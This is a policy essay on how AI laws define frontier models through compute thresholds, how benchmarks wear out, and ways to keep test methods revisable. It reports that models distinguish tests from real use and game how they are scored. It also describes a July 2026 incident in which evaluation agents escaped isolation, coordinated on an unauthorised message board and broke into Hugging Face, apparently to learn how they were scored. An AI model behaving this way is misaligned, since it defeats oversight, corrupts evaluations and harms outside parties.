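A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ operations. At realistic speeds, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about four months to perform them. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

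SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Unlike the AI Act's preamble, the definition doesn't mention the computing used when a larger model writes training text for a smaller one. It also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer a question, so better tools and more attempts can make a model far more capable without adding to the count.

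Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. The estimate is uncertain and concerns how well models predict text, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

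Better evidence came from the developer Anthropic, whose chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

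In a discussion forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reported a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models would fall below SB 53's threshold as the law counts it. Another participant pointed out that "most" allows Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold.

One such model is enough to make Anthropic a "frontier developer" under SB 53. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only before the release of a new frontier model, and it encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with smaller models. The law would not apply at all to a rival that matched Anthropic's smaller models but never trained a larger one.

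### Why legislators still count compute

Compute has practical advantages that few other measures share. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that measuring it costs little compared with testing a model. The paper recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using tests to decide what precautions a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after his veto, also prefers compute to other measures of cost but says it works best combined with other criteria. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's compute and revenue thresholds as clear and narrow, but says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

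Hooker (2024) was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Kaplan's disclosure supports her. It also weakens the argument that outsiders can check whether a model is covered, because their estimates of these models' compute were typically too high. A filter that relied on those estimates would have caught too many models rather than too few.

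The laws differ more in what surrounds the number than in the number itself.

| Rule | Training compute | What else decides coverage | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | The model's potential for serious misuse | Commerce Department |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶, including later training | General-purpose use, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | State legislature, after yearly recommendations |
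| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | The Commission can add a smaller model, and a developer can argue that a larger one should not count | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered cheaper models made by "distillation", in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. This addressed a gap that a lower threshold would not close. The European design best tolerates a badly chosen threshold, because officials can correct its errors one model at a time. To add a model, however, they must first notice it and have tests good enough to justify adding it.

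Replacing compute with a measure of ability would solve some of these problems and create others. The June 2026 order on frontier models uses a classified test of cyber abilities, so a developer can't know for certain whether a model is covered until it exists, and outsiders may never know. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, so progress would depend on readiness instead of a date. But Kaplan notes that loss depends only on the first stage of training, not on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A developer held to a fixed limit on loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan finds loss an excellent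 research tool but thinks a limit on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

### Tests that wear out in eighteen months

A compute threshold at least keeps its meaning over time, since an operation in 2026 is the same as one in 2023, whereas what a test of ability measures changes.

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from a software project and runs the project's own tests on the proposed repair. When it appeared in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. Some problems were vague or unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that professional developers had checked by hand. It soon became one of the standard measures of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems during training, and more than half of the difficult problems it audited had serious flaws, such as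 tests that rejected correct repairs.

SWE-bench Verified, a careful test made by people with money and expertise, lasted eighteen months. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take that long to start. If Congress had named the test in such a bill in August 2024, companies would have begun reporting their scores at about the time OpenAI abandoned it.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data, became too easy even faster. Models' success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, according to an account reposted by 53AI. The same account quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. A regulator who had set a limit at 20 hours could not have told whether a model exceeded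 it.

A test can also be wrong from the start. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for "construct validity", meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Many benchmarks tried to measure concepts whose definitions researchers dispute, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Most of these benchmarks were research tools with no legal deadline, so although deadlines can make poor measurement worse, it was already common without them.

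The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in how testers score them. Older product tests didn't have this problem, since a car doesn't perform differently because it is in a crash test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a test method can keep producing good results after it has stopped predicting how they behave in real use.

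### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with a large number of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools). The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

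Testers therefore lost control of the models and potentially of the scores, since a high score means little if the model may have found out how to earn it. The incident also complicates the usual advice to test models with good tools, many attempts and few safeguards. These conditions give evaluators a truer picture of a model's abilities, but they also make an escape more damaging. A testing method from 2024 might have assumed that an ordinary isolated network was enough, because no model at the time could have broken out of one. A law that fixed that method would have required unsafe testing two years later.

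California's reporting law, SB 53, was in force at the time, but the state decided that the break-in didn't meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had drawn the definition narrowly to spare companies trivial reports, but it excluded one of the most informative AI accidents so far.

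California's response shows how fast a rule can start to change after an accident. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting proposals, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting, standards set by the state and independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They came four months after the accident, but the legislature still has to act on them.

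This lesson came in July without anyone being physically hurt, but a state that waits for accidents before revising its rules can't count on the next one being as mild.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 also has a planned review. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must assess recent evidence by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The official list of state reports gives no end date for this duty.

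The department can only recommend changes, but earlier proposals would have let state officials make them. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but late amendments replaced that power with the yearly recommendations. One reasonable argument for the change is that a regulator who can redefine a law's scope can greatly extend it without a vote. But the change also means that the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until legislators agree to move it.

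The department accepted public comments on the first review only until June 1, 2026, before the July break-in and Kaplan's disclosure. Commenters therefore couldn't take either event into account, although staff still can. The review also covers only those three definitions, which don't include the one that kept the break-in out of the reporting system.

The review's criteria also favour compute. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A measure of ability does badly on the first criterion because developers can't run it on a model they haven't trained. The most likely outcome is probably a different compute threshold, or one that combines compute with something else.

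SB 53 is meant to make companies disclose information that later laws can use, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. But the mandatory reports cover models above the threshold, so the department will have the least information about the models the threshold misses. Those are the models it most needs to know about when deciding where the threshold should be.

### Fifty years of five-year reviews

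The Clean Air Act is the longest test of whether scheduled reviews work. Since 1977 it has required the EPA to review its national standards for six common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of outside scientists. The agency has often been late. It went 17 years between decisions on carbon monoxide (1994 to 2011) and 14 years between decisions on nitrogen dioxide (1996 to 2010).

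The worst case was the lead standard, which the EPA set in 1978. The agency reviewed the evidence around 1990 and decided not to propose a change, although researchers had by then linked much lower exposures to harm in children. In 2008 it lowered the standard to a tenth of the old level, after environmentalists sued and a court set a deadline. The Mercatus readers rated the analysis for the new standard among the best of that year.

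The five-year deadlines did not ensure that reviews happened on time, but they gave outsiders a legal duty they could enforce. OSHA had no such duty to review its 1971 exposure limits, and most of them are still in place. SB 53 falls between these two cases, because a court might order the Department of Technology to deliver an overdue report but cannot order the legislature to act on it.

How an agency prepares for a review matters as well as how often it holds one. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, searched American environmental, health and safety programmes for cases where the government had committed in advance to reconsider a policy and also made a systematic effort to gather the evidence it would need, and found that such cases were rare. Their initial survey can't give a precise rate, but it agrees with Ellig's finding that agencies seldom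 plan to check a rule's results.

The standard for fine particles in air, one of their examples, shows what such an effort involves. When the EPA introduced it in 1997, industry attacked the studies behind it. Congress paid for a large research programme, the National Academies advised on its priorities, and an independent institute reanalysed the disputed data and largely confirmed the original results in 2000. The EPA didn't make its next decision until 2006, after nine years instead of five. But by then it could answer the main scientific objections, which it couldn't have done by reviewing the same studies again on a fixed date.

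Officials could pay for checks on an AI test method as soon as they adopt it. Researchers could compare a model's scores before release with what people do with it afterwards, and record what the tests missed. Without such checks, a yearly review is likely to consist of a few officials reading comments.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, since the rule disappears unless they renew it. In some ways it is the reverse of a hammer provision, because delay removes protection instead of imposing a default.

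American security rules for chemical plants combined an expiry date with a short rulemaking deadline. In October 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim final rules on protecting these plants from terrorists, and set the programme to end after three years. The department published the rules on time, but in 2013 GAO estimated that it could take another seven to nine years to clear the backlog of plants' security plans awaiting review. Congress renewed the programme repeatedly, and in the 2014 renewal it created a faster route for lower-risk plants, which is the sort of improvement an expiry date is supposed to prompt.

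In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for another renewal. Because the programme had an expiry date, one senator was able to end it by blocking the renewal. Inspectors lost their authority to enter the plants, although almost nobody in Congress had concluded that the rules were out of date.

The Department of Health and Human Services tried a broader version in January 2021. It issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them, generally every ten years. It said the usual duty to review old rules had not produced enough reviews. Opponents sued, and the next administration withdrew the rule in 2022 before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken so much staff time. An agency that can't keep up with its reviews may well lose good rules along with obsolete ones.

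It would be safer for AI rules to keep the duty to test but let approved test methods expire. A law could permanently require developers to test for cyber abilities, but stop accepting any particular test as sufficient after, say, eighteen months unless an independent body had rechecked it. If the recheck was late, developers would have to justify their own method in the meantime. That would give them a reason to want the official test renewed, and the duty to test would still protect the public.

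### Keeping the method out of the law

The simplest way to keep a method from becoming fixed in law is to leave it out of the law. American agencies often instead "incorporate by reference" a private technical standard, which makes its text binding. Federal rules limit this to a named edition, so if the standards body later improves the standard, the old edition remains law until the agency completes another rulemaking.

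Britain's rules on hazardous substances at work are easier to revise than OSHA's. Employers have a lasting duty to control exposure, and the Health and Safety Executive keeps the numerical limits in a separate document that it can revise without a new act of Parliament. It issued revised editions in 2011, 2018 and 2020, while most of OSHA's limits stayed the same. The easier procedure partly explains the difference, but EU directives had also obliged Britain to adopt many of the new limits.

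NIST's recent work on evaluation is even easier to revise because it isn't binding. In January 2026 the agency published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* followed in February and covers how far a score on one set of questions supports a claim about similar questions. Both focus on how to measure well with any test rather than naming tests for developers to pass. This advice should stay useful longer than SWE-bench Verified did, because developers will still need to report the uncertainty in their results after the questions change.

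But developers can ignore voluntary guidance or follow only the convenient parts. If the law also lets each company write its own framework, as SB 53 does, a company may choose an undemanding method. British law partly addresses this problem through approved codes of practice. An employer may depart from a code, but if prosecuted, it must show that it met the duty in some other way. Harmonised standards under the AI Act have a similar effect but are likely to take much longer to revise.

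For AI tests, an official body would need to be able to replace a method within a few months, publish its reasons and invite comments on the new version while people are already using it. It could also commit to starting a revision without waiting for the next annual date if, for example, several models score above 90% on a test or a model below a compute threshold matches one above it. Kaplan's disclosure would have met the second condition if any of those smaller Claude models had matched a larger model that the law covers.
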